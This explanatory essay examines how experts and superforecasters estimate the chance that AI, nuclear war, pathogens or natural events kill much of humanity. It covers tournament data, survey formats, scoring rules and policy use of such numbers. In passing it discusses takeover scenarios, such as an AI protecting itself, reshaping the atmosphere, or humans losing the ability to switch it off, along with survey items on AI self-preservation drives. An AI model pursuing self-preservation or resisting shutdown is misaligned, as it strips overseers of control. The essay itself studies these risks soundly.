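Paying people for accuracy is difficult when a question won't be resolved until 2100, and pointless if the outcome is extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and score higher the closer their predictions are. The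 organisers also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

A catastrophe meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. The organisers feared that a discussion of deadly pathogens might give someone ideas, so they asked about those only in private surveys, without written reasons. These are the median estimates for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
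|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants estimated the totals separately, so they don't equal the sums of the rows.

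A comparison of risks needs a single, stated threshold because the ranking can change with the threshold. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

The teams' written arguments explain the reversal. Many forecasters thought a nuclear war would spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and people on remote islands. Some made the same point about AI, noting that the Sahara alone has about two million inhabitants and that a machine protecting itself from its rivals would have no reason to hunt them down. Others replied that a machine could kill people everywhere without hunting them down, for example by changing the atmosphere for its own purposes.

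The experts' figures are harder to compare across rows, because each row comes from different people. About 30 AI specialists supplied the AI figures, 13 nuclear specialists the nuclear figures, and only 7 biologists and health specialists the final pathogen figures. AI specialists rated AI at 12% and nuclear specialists rated nuclear weapons at 8%. This gap could mean that AI is more dangerous or that AI specialists worry more. The superforecasters answered every row themselves, so their ranking doesn't have this problem.

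The sample of experts was also unusual. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth on this measure, called the reciprocal score, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, though that group included only five experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another. They are a small community that has spent years comparing forecasts, so a high score may reflect how well they know each other more than how well they predict events.

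### Why four months of argument changed few minds

When the tournament ended, the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Some participants blamed the format. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, which left little time for the few that mattered. He met no one with deep expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

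These complaints are reasonable but can't be the main explanation. In the institute's later collaboration, 22 people discussed only AI risk for weeks, and they hardly changed their minds either.

A better explanation is that the two groups expected much the same near future. They gave similar forecasts for AI's scores on three standard tests in 2030, so neither could expect the next few years to prove the other wrong. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk*, they turned out equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. They disagreed about how to interpret the same progress. Many superforecasters remembered decades of exaggerated claims about AI and suspected more of the same. McCluskey thought such claims had recently become understated, but in 2022 he couldn't find evidence that would convince them.

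Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if people weighed each piece of evidence methodically. They find it easier to explain if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when they cannot be proved wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Temperament may also play a part, because people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease.

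After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The answers help to locate the disagreement.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The first row differs from the earlier table because it includes only people who answered this later survey. If the two groups agreed on when AGI will arrive, the gap between their estimates would shrink only a little. Extending the forecast period by a century closes most of the remaining gap, because the superforecasters' estimate triples while the experts' barely rises. So much of the dispute seems to be about how quickly a disaster would follow AGI. However, the two conditional questions did not specify a cause of extinction,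 and the experts' medians come from small groups.

Forecasters on Metaculus were more worried than the superforecasters and changed their estimates faster. In summer 2022 they gave a 30% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, including 6% for AI. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the figures were 38% and 15%, so AI's share of the risk had risen from a fifth to two-fifths. When the institute went back to some tournament participants in May 2023, few wanted to change their estimates. For near-extinction, which Metaculus defines as the loss of more than 95% of humanity, the site's forecasts from 2021 to 2023 were about 1.9% for AI and 0.17% for disease.

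### AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes over 70 years

The table below applies the five steps to three threats. Each cell gives a range, with a middle value in brackets. The column just before the evidence column is the product of the two columns to its left.

| Threat | Event within 70 years | Kills over a tenth of humanity, if it happens | Both | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 20–80% (55%) | 1–20% (10%) | 0.2–16% (5.5%) | Judgement for both factors |
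| Super-eruption | 0.01–1.3% (0.41%) | 5–50% (10%) | 0.0005–0.65% (0.04%) | Dated eruptions; judgement for harm |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 0.0005–0.0006% (0.0005%) | 10–100% (50%) | 0.00005–0.0006% (0.00025%) | Telescope surveys; judgement for harm |

Multiplying survey answers gave chances of arrival from somewhat under 30% to about 80%. The 1% at the low end of the next column is the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 given AGI. It is a conservative figure here, because extinction is much worse than losing a tenth of humanity and AGI is weaker than superintelligence. The 10% is the LEAP experts' median estimate of the chance of losing a tenth of humanity if AI progress is rapid. The 20% comes from dividing the 12% chance of catastrophe that the tournament's AI experts gave by a 60% chance that the machine arrives, which assumes that the catastrophe depends on its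 arrival.

The chances of harm from the volcano and the asteroid are rough assumptions, though the 10% for an eruption has some support. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.46%. The superforecasters gave a 0.05% chance that natural causes other than disease would kill a tenth of humanity in that period. Together, these two estimates imply that at most about one super-eruption in nine would kill that many people. The table leaves out smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region but would be very unlikely to kill 800 million people.

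At the middle values, superintelligence is about 140 times as likely as a super-eruption to cause the catastrophe, and a super-eruption is about 160 times as likely as the asteroid. One way to test these rankings is to move each figure to the end of its range that least supports them.

The lowest estimate for superintelligence, 0.2%, is more than 300 times the highest estimate for an asteroid. If the telescope surveys had removed none of the asteroid risk, the asteroid estimate would be 0.01%, and the superintelligence estimate would still be 20 times as high. Even the sceptics in the institute's later collaboration gave AI 0.12%, far above the asteroid estimate.

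A super-eruption could be more likely than superintelligence, because its range goes up to 0.65% and superintelligence's goes down to 0.2%. If the true figures could lie anywhere in their ranges, with every doubling equally likely, the super-eruption would be more likely only about 2% of the time. The asteroid could also be slightly more likely than the super-eruption, but only if the asteroid's figure were at the very top of its range and the super-eruption's at the very bottom.

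The ranking of AI above asteroids may depend on how the question was asked, which the ranges don't account for. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving, it ranks below the highest asteroid estimate only if its chance of killing a tenth of humanity is under one in 33,000. No group of experts has given a median close to that, but experts might give much lower figures in the "1 in X" format that lowered college graduates' estimates. In the comments on the tournament's announcement, one of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities, and among experts, who had settled views. A reader replied that even a much weaker effect could lower the estimates a thousandfold, which could be true even if the employee is right.

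The comparison is similar under the stricter threshold of extinction. Humanity's long survival implies that the chance of natural extinction over 70 years is below about 0.08%, or below 0.48% on the most cautious calculation. The experts' estimate of 3% for extinction by AI is above both limits. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above only the lower limit, but it is about ninety times their own estimate for extinction from natural causes other than disease.

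### Can a judgement share a table with a measured frequency?

Some readers will object that a single table makes telescope counts and opinions look equally solid.

The difference is real, but some rows combine historical counts with judgement. The volcano row is half judgement, because nobody has counted how many super-eruptions kill a tenth of humanity. The pandemic estimates mix the two even more. The tournament's teams worked out from history that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity in a five-year period about once every 300 years, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was 3.63% and the biology experts' was 8.14%. Most of them had lowered the historical figure to account for modern medicine, which was a matter of opinion. For nuclear war, forecasters disagreed about what to count. Some counted the two bombings of 1945 separately,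 some treated them as one event, and others started from zero because neither bombing came close to killing a tenth of humanity. One team noted that such choices can change the estimate tenfold or more.

The asteroid and AI figures both express confidence in the sense of Kaplan and Garrick's lottery basket, but they aren't equally stable, so the objection is partly valid. A new telescope survey might change the asteroid figure slightly, whereas a differently worded question or a different panel could change the AI figure severalfold, and on Metaculus it more than doubled in a year. It would therefore be foolish to treat 5.5% as a measurement, or to use middle values alone to rank two threats whose ranges overlap. But the claim that superintelligence is a more likely cause of mass death than a kilometre-wide asteroid would hold even if the estimates were off by a factor of a hundred.

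The usual reply to the objection is that funding decisions require the comparison anyway. A government that pays for asteroid surveys and spends nothing on AI safety has ranked the two, at least implicitly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculated how much a benevolent planner would pay to lower the risk that AI wipes out humanity, and found that even a low probability justifies large sums. This kind of argument works with the lowest estimates of AI risk, provided that the money would reduce the risk.

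The table doesn't show how easily each risk can be reduced or how much is already spent on it. Halving the asteroid risk would remove 0.000125 percentage points. Reducing the AI risk by a thousandth would remove 0.0055 points, or 44 times as much, but astronomers know how to find asteroids, and nobody is sure which AI research would achieve even that small reduction. The best way to divide money among risks also depends on what others already spend. The tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe. When the superforecasters had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, by the end of the tournament they gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI.

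The reply justifies a published table only if readers can see which figures are counts and which are opinions, whose opinions they are, when those people gave them, and exactly what they were asked. Readers also need to know where the table counts a pandemic caused by AI, and whether the estimates assume that people will act to prevent the disaster, as Ord's do. The ranges matter most because they show that a supervolcano could be more dangerous than superintelligence, even though the middle values make superintelligence look 140 times as dangerous.

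## Testing whether the estimates deserve trust

Readers can test an estimate for superintelligence even without craters or ash layers to check it against, although an estimate that passes every test can still be wrong. They can find out how someone arrived at the number, see whether a different question format changes it, compare it with the same person's other answers, look at forecasters' track records, and ask why well-informed people disagree.

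### How someone arrived at the number

On 9 September 2026, two experts put figures on the chance that AI will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend. A day after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the race to build superintelligence, Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The BBC's *Newsnight* then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about that prediction. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1% "very foolish", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

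Both statements are clearer than a magazine's "high" because they name the event (the death of all humans) and the deadline (about September 2036). Hubinger was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

Hubinger's figure therefore combines two probabilities he didn't publish: that the machine arrives by 2036, and that it then kills everyone in the time left. To get more than 10% overall, he must put the second above 20% if he gives arrival a 50% chance, or above 50% if he gives arrival a 20% chance. A critic can't tell whether to argue with him about the speed of AI progress or about how dangerous the machine would be. His ">10%" also has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%.

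Hinton said on CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a "wild guess", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In an interview reported by Fortune, he said that the chance of machines taking control is very likely above 1% and below 99%, and called his own figure of 10–20% a "wild guess". In 2024, he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that 10–20% took account of what everyone he knew believed. His public figure therefore partly reflects his colleagues' opinions, so treating his estimate and theirs as independent counts some opinions twice.

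By October 2026, Hinton was telling the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of the interview. He compared the figure to a warning that a car has a 10% chance of overturning. Nobody would get in, and the number is meant to show that the risk is serious. That is a reasonable use of a number, but it doesn't justify listing 10% in a table beside a calculated asteroid risk.

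Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). He is right about Hinton's 10%, but he has no better method for his own estimate of a 0% chance that AI destroys the world by 2030. Hinton replied that Huang wants to sell more chips. Critics similarly suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. A financial motive is a reason to check an estimate more carefully, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

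Numbers also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, described Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which is a much stronger claim because it puts the same 10% within four years instead of ten. She may have been thinking of Coxon, who wrote that AI developers believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Newsnight* interview, mistakenly attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon. Even accurate reports give a skewed sample, because an AI researcher who says 0.5% rarely makes headlines.

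In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed how researchers arrive at such numbers. The methods include one person's opinion, surveys, prediction markets, large computer models, and fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that would have to combine to cause a disaster. They judged each method by its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use it, and how useful it is for communication and policy. They found no single best method. Their main criticism was that people who study existential risk often cite numbers from poor applications of a method when better applications exist.

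Seth Baum, a risk researcher, went through the ten methods again in his reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), and found that the easier ones generally give worse results. By that standard, a figure in a social media post ranks lowest, and a months-long tournament ranks well above it. But extra effort improves estimates less for superintelligence than for volcanoes, because someone still has to supply most of the branch probabilities in a superintelligence fault tree by judgement.

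### Changing the answer format

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, college graduates gave a median chance of extinction from AI of 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Someone with a settled belief about a risk should give the same estimate in any format.

That comparison changes two things, so we can't tell whether the examples or the format made the difference. The examples could have lowered the answers by reminding people how small a chance can be. The format could also matter, because a box for percentages encourages whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. A box for "1 in X" may encourage lower answers, because extra zeros are easy to type. So the lower answer isn't necessarily what the graduates believed, and many of them probably had no definite number in mind until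 someone asked.

The size of the effect surprised staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. Commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement of the tournament results, one employee said the organisers had thought a lot about the effects of wording but had not spent much time on this one.

To separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples, organisers could divide AI researchers at random into four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and in each pair one group would see the examples first. If all four medians came out between 2% and 8%, the usual estimate of 5% would seem fairly reliable. If the medians differed a thousandfold, nobody should rely on any of them.

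The institute has also prioritized better methods for small probabilities. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* describes the aims of measuring how reliably forecasters handle small probabilities and finding questions that reduce their errors. A reader there suggests recalculating the tournament's results to exclude people who handle small probabilities badly, or to give them less weight.

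Experts can also make comparative judgements, which avoid both percentages and large numbers. For example, an interviewer could ask whether extinction from AI by 2096 is more or less likely than ten heads in a row from a fair coin (about one in 1,000). If the expert says "more", the interviewer asks about five heads (one in 32); if she says "less", the interviewer asks about twenty (about one in a million). A few answers place her belief between two known chances. If she has also given a percentage, the interviewer can check whether it falls between them.

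Practice with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, found that some forecasts were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. In one set of 161 forecasts, 13 were no higher than about one in eight trillion. Nobody has evidence that extinction is impossible, so the forecasters who answered zero presumably meant "extremely unlikely".

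A single forecast of zero can greatly change the combined estimate. Suppose four people answer 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0%. The mean is 2.8% and the median is 0.55%, but the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, is zero. Leaving out the zero, as the analysis did, raises the geometric mean to 1%.

The format also matters when the estimates are published. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Some readers think one in 700 is a greater risk than one in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Using a single denominator avoids this mistake. For example, the middle estimates over 70 years are 41,000 in 10 million for a super-eruption and 50 in 10 million for a kilometre-wide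 asteroid.

### Checking that the answers fit together

One person's answers can contradict each other even if no single answer can be tested against events. An event can't be less likely over a longer period than over a shorter one within it, and a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The overall chance of a disaster must also equal the average of its conditional chances, weighted by how likely each condition is.

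Suppose an invented rater, Priya, gives these answers:

| Event by 2096 | Priya's answer |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | 70% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 6% |
| AI causes human extinction | 8% |
| AI causes human extinction, if superintelligence arrives | 5% |
| AI causes human extinction, if it doesn't arrive | 1% |

Each answer looks reasonable by itself. But extinction kills more than a tenth of humanity, so its chance can't be 8% if the chance of the broader disaster is 6%. Her conditional answers imply a third figure:

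0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 1% = 3.8%.

Priya could make her answers consistent by lowering her 8% to 3.8%. But if she still trusts the 8% on reflection, she has to raise other answers instead. The test shows that at least one of her answers is wrong, and she has to work out which.

People who contradict themselves in this way would accept a pair of bets that together are certain to lose them money. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2050 but only 30% by 2096. She should be willing to buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by 2050, and to sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by 2096. If it arrives by 2050, she collects a dollar and owes a dollar, so she loses 10 cents overall. She also loses 10 cents if it has not arrived by 2096. If it arrives between those dates, she loses $1.10.

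Published medians can seem to contradict each other even when every respondent is consistent. AI Impacts' respondents seemed to think extinction through loss of control more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, but different people answered the two questions. If the same people had answered both, a higher median for the narrower event would prove that some of them had contradicted themselves.

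The same rules can show that two people disagree less than they appear to. One person could believe both Huang's 0% by 2030 and Hubinger's 10% by 2036 if she expected dangerous machines to arrive only after 2030. To find out whether Huang and Hubinger disagree, someone would have to ask them about the same year. The rules also imply that anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% by 2036 must accept more than 10% over 70 years, by 2096. That is over three times the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100.

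Consistent answers can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives every disaster a 0% chance never contradicts herself.

### What a track record can show

For ordinary questions, the best test is to compare forecasts with what happened. Calibration compares each stated chance with how often the events given that chance occurred. If a forecaster gives five events a 90% chance each and four happen, her 90% forecasts were slightly too confident, since 80% of those events happened. If she gives five other events a 20% chance each and one happens, her 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

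The Brier score measures accuracy with the average squared error:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. The forecaster's score is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.165.

Someone who answered 50% to all ten questions would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly half the events happened. But those answers would not help anyone tell which events were more likely, and their Brier score would be worse, at 0.25.

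Neither measure can check a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate a score if extinction happened. These forecasts can only be scored if humanity survives, so the lowest estimate will always get the best score, even if the danger was real and people were lucky.

The difference in score would also be tiny. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the experts at 3%. If humanity survives, the experts' Brier score will be worse by about 0.0009. Lowering a forecast for an ordinary event from 60% to 59.9% worsens the score by nearly as much when the event happens.

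Survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for either forecast, because it has a 97% chance if the experts are right and a 99.6% chance if the superforecasters are. Separating the two forecasts would require observing about a hundred planets like ours. The chance that all hundred survive is about 5% if each faces a 3% risk, compared with 68% if each faces a 0.38% risk.

Researchers therefore have to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. Karger and colleagues warned before the tournament that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 shorter-term questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their accuracy on those questions is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

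Both groups underestimated AI. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because events given an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. But other forecasts have also underestimated AI. In 2026, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its LEAP panel is substantially underestimating AI progress.

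The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* found the same error in estimates of disease risk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most experts didn't expect AI to match those teams until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the 0.3% was out of date. At a constant rate, a yearly chance of 0.3% becomes 19% over 70 years, and 1.5% becomes 65%.

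These results suggest that experts' dates for advanced AI are too late, but that matters much less over 70 years than over ten or twenty. LEAP's answers imply a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039. If the chance rises evenly between the dates the experts gave, it reaches about 78% by 2096. If everything happens ten years earlier than they expect, the chance by 2039 nearly doubles to 38%, but the chance by 2096 rises only to 80%. The answers also imply a 20% chance that most panelists will not agree before 2100 that such a machine exists. That estimate could be wrong too, and no short-term question tests it.

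An expert who correctly forecast every benchmark score until 2035 might still be unable to predict what a superintelligent machine would do, including whether it would kill people. For 70-year forecasts, the track record is therefore a reason to raise the estimated chance of arrival slightly, but it gives no clear reason to change the estimated chance of catastrophe if such a machine arrives.

Another possible guide is the tournament's reciprocal score, which measures how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well plausibly understand their opponents'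 arguments best, which would favour the lower estimates.

A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others partly share their views. Suppose that most forecasters say 1%, and that each person guesses the others' answer by taking the midpoint between 1% and her own estimate. Someone who believes 0.4% will guess 0.7%, which is nearly right, while someone who believes 32% will guess 16.5%, which is far off. The second person guesses badly because her opinion is unusual, and would do so even if she were right about extinction.

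### Why informed people disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the chance that AI destroys humanity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and the 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

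| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
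| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People in the other expect AI to act on its own behalf and become hard to control.

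Judging by their averages, the three groups nearly agree that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. They disagree far more about whether people could still turn such a system off and whether it will arrive soon enough to worry about. Two experts could therefore expect the same drives and still give very different chances of disaster.

The first and third rows also show that people can consider a risk overstated without considering it negligible. Since 77% of respondents agreed with one statement and 43% with the other, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who thinks Hinton's 10% is far too high may still consider a 1% risk worth studying.

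Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field's summary gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which conflicts with the 63% because it would mean that 79% had never heard of it.) Field concludes that teaching the basic concepts should come first. But the lack of worry could instead explain the lack of knowledge, since people who consider the danger imaginary have little reason to read about it. The most worried respondents, however, knew slightly less about machine learning.

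The column for safety researchers warrants caution. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers Field reached had taken part in a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

If disagreements like these explain the numbers, a single probability leaves out the useful part of each expert's view. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if people can always turn the machine off and 20% if they can't. One thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose that ability, and the other thinks 90%. Their overall estimates are 2.1% and 18%, which average to about 10%, a figure neither believes. Asking them how likely people are to lose the ability to turn the machine off would at least identify the engineering question they disagree on, which researchers can study.

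### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found neither past cases nor a theory behind such estimates, have two further objections to using them in policy. They argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting rare disasters, so a government can't tell a good forecaster from a bad one. They also argue that a government that restricts its citizens' freedom should give them reasons they can examine, which a private hunch doesn't provide. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the danger turns out to be negligible.

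Shendruk is blunter, and calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks surveying many experts only combines many baseless numbers into one. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A public database has collected more than 1,600 alleged cases of these, including deepfake scams and accidents with self-driving cars. Such talk could be a distraction even if the 10% were well founded. She goes too far when she claims that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. Her evidence is AI Impacts' admission that experts often forecast badly, which doesn't compare them with the public.

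The philosopher Huw Price replies to this kind of argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. In court, the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. Emergency room doctors treat chest pain as serious until tests show otherwise, since they would rather examine many healthy people than send home one with a heart attack. Price thinks the danger from AI should be treated like chest pain, so people who dismiss it have to show that it is small.

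Price's main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put it at about one in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so the engineers were far closer. Informed judgement can therefore be valuable without a long record of past cases. But nobody knows superintelligent machines as well as those engineers knew the shuttle, which already existed. As he acknowledges, the people who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part that failed.

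Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how safe AI should be. He estimates that about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to humanity. Even the lowest median in the tournament is far above that limit. He then considers the objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could justify banning almost anything. He replies that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

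That reply relies on the numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. It also depends on the format of the question. A 5% chance is 500,000 times Price's limit, but the graduates' other answer, one in 15 million, is below it. Price's principle is easier to defend if it starts from the fact that nobody can show the risk to be as low as one in 10 million. In that form, it supports cheap precautions, such as research and safety tests. It gives less support to a long ban on advanced AI, because a mistaken ban could also do serious harm, for example by delaying new medicines.

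Others would keep the numbers but publish ranges. Hanania asks what an outsider should do when a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. One of his readers answers that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, because in either case people should try to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Another reader points out that some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI. Suppose a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict rules, but would say 10% without them. A government that relaxes the rules because the risk is only 1% has misread her estimate. Organisers can prevent this by asking for both figures.

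Baum's reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox offers a way to decide how much precision a government needs. He argues that a decision only sometimes requires the probability of a catastrophe, and that analysts should start from the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is. Suppose also that a government would pay $100 trillion to prevent a certain extinction. The measure is worth its cost if

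p × 0.01 × $100 trillion > $1 billion, so p > 0.1%.

Researchers who say 1%, researchers who say 25%, and the superforecasters at 0.38% should all support the measure. If it cost $150 billion, the chance would have to be above 15% to justify it, and they would disagree about whether to pay. The government would gain from a better estimate only in that case.
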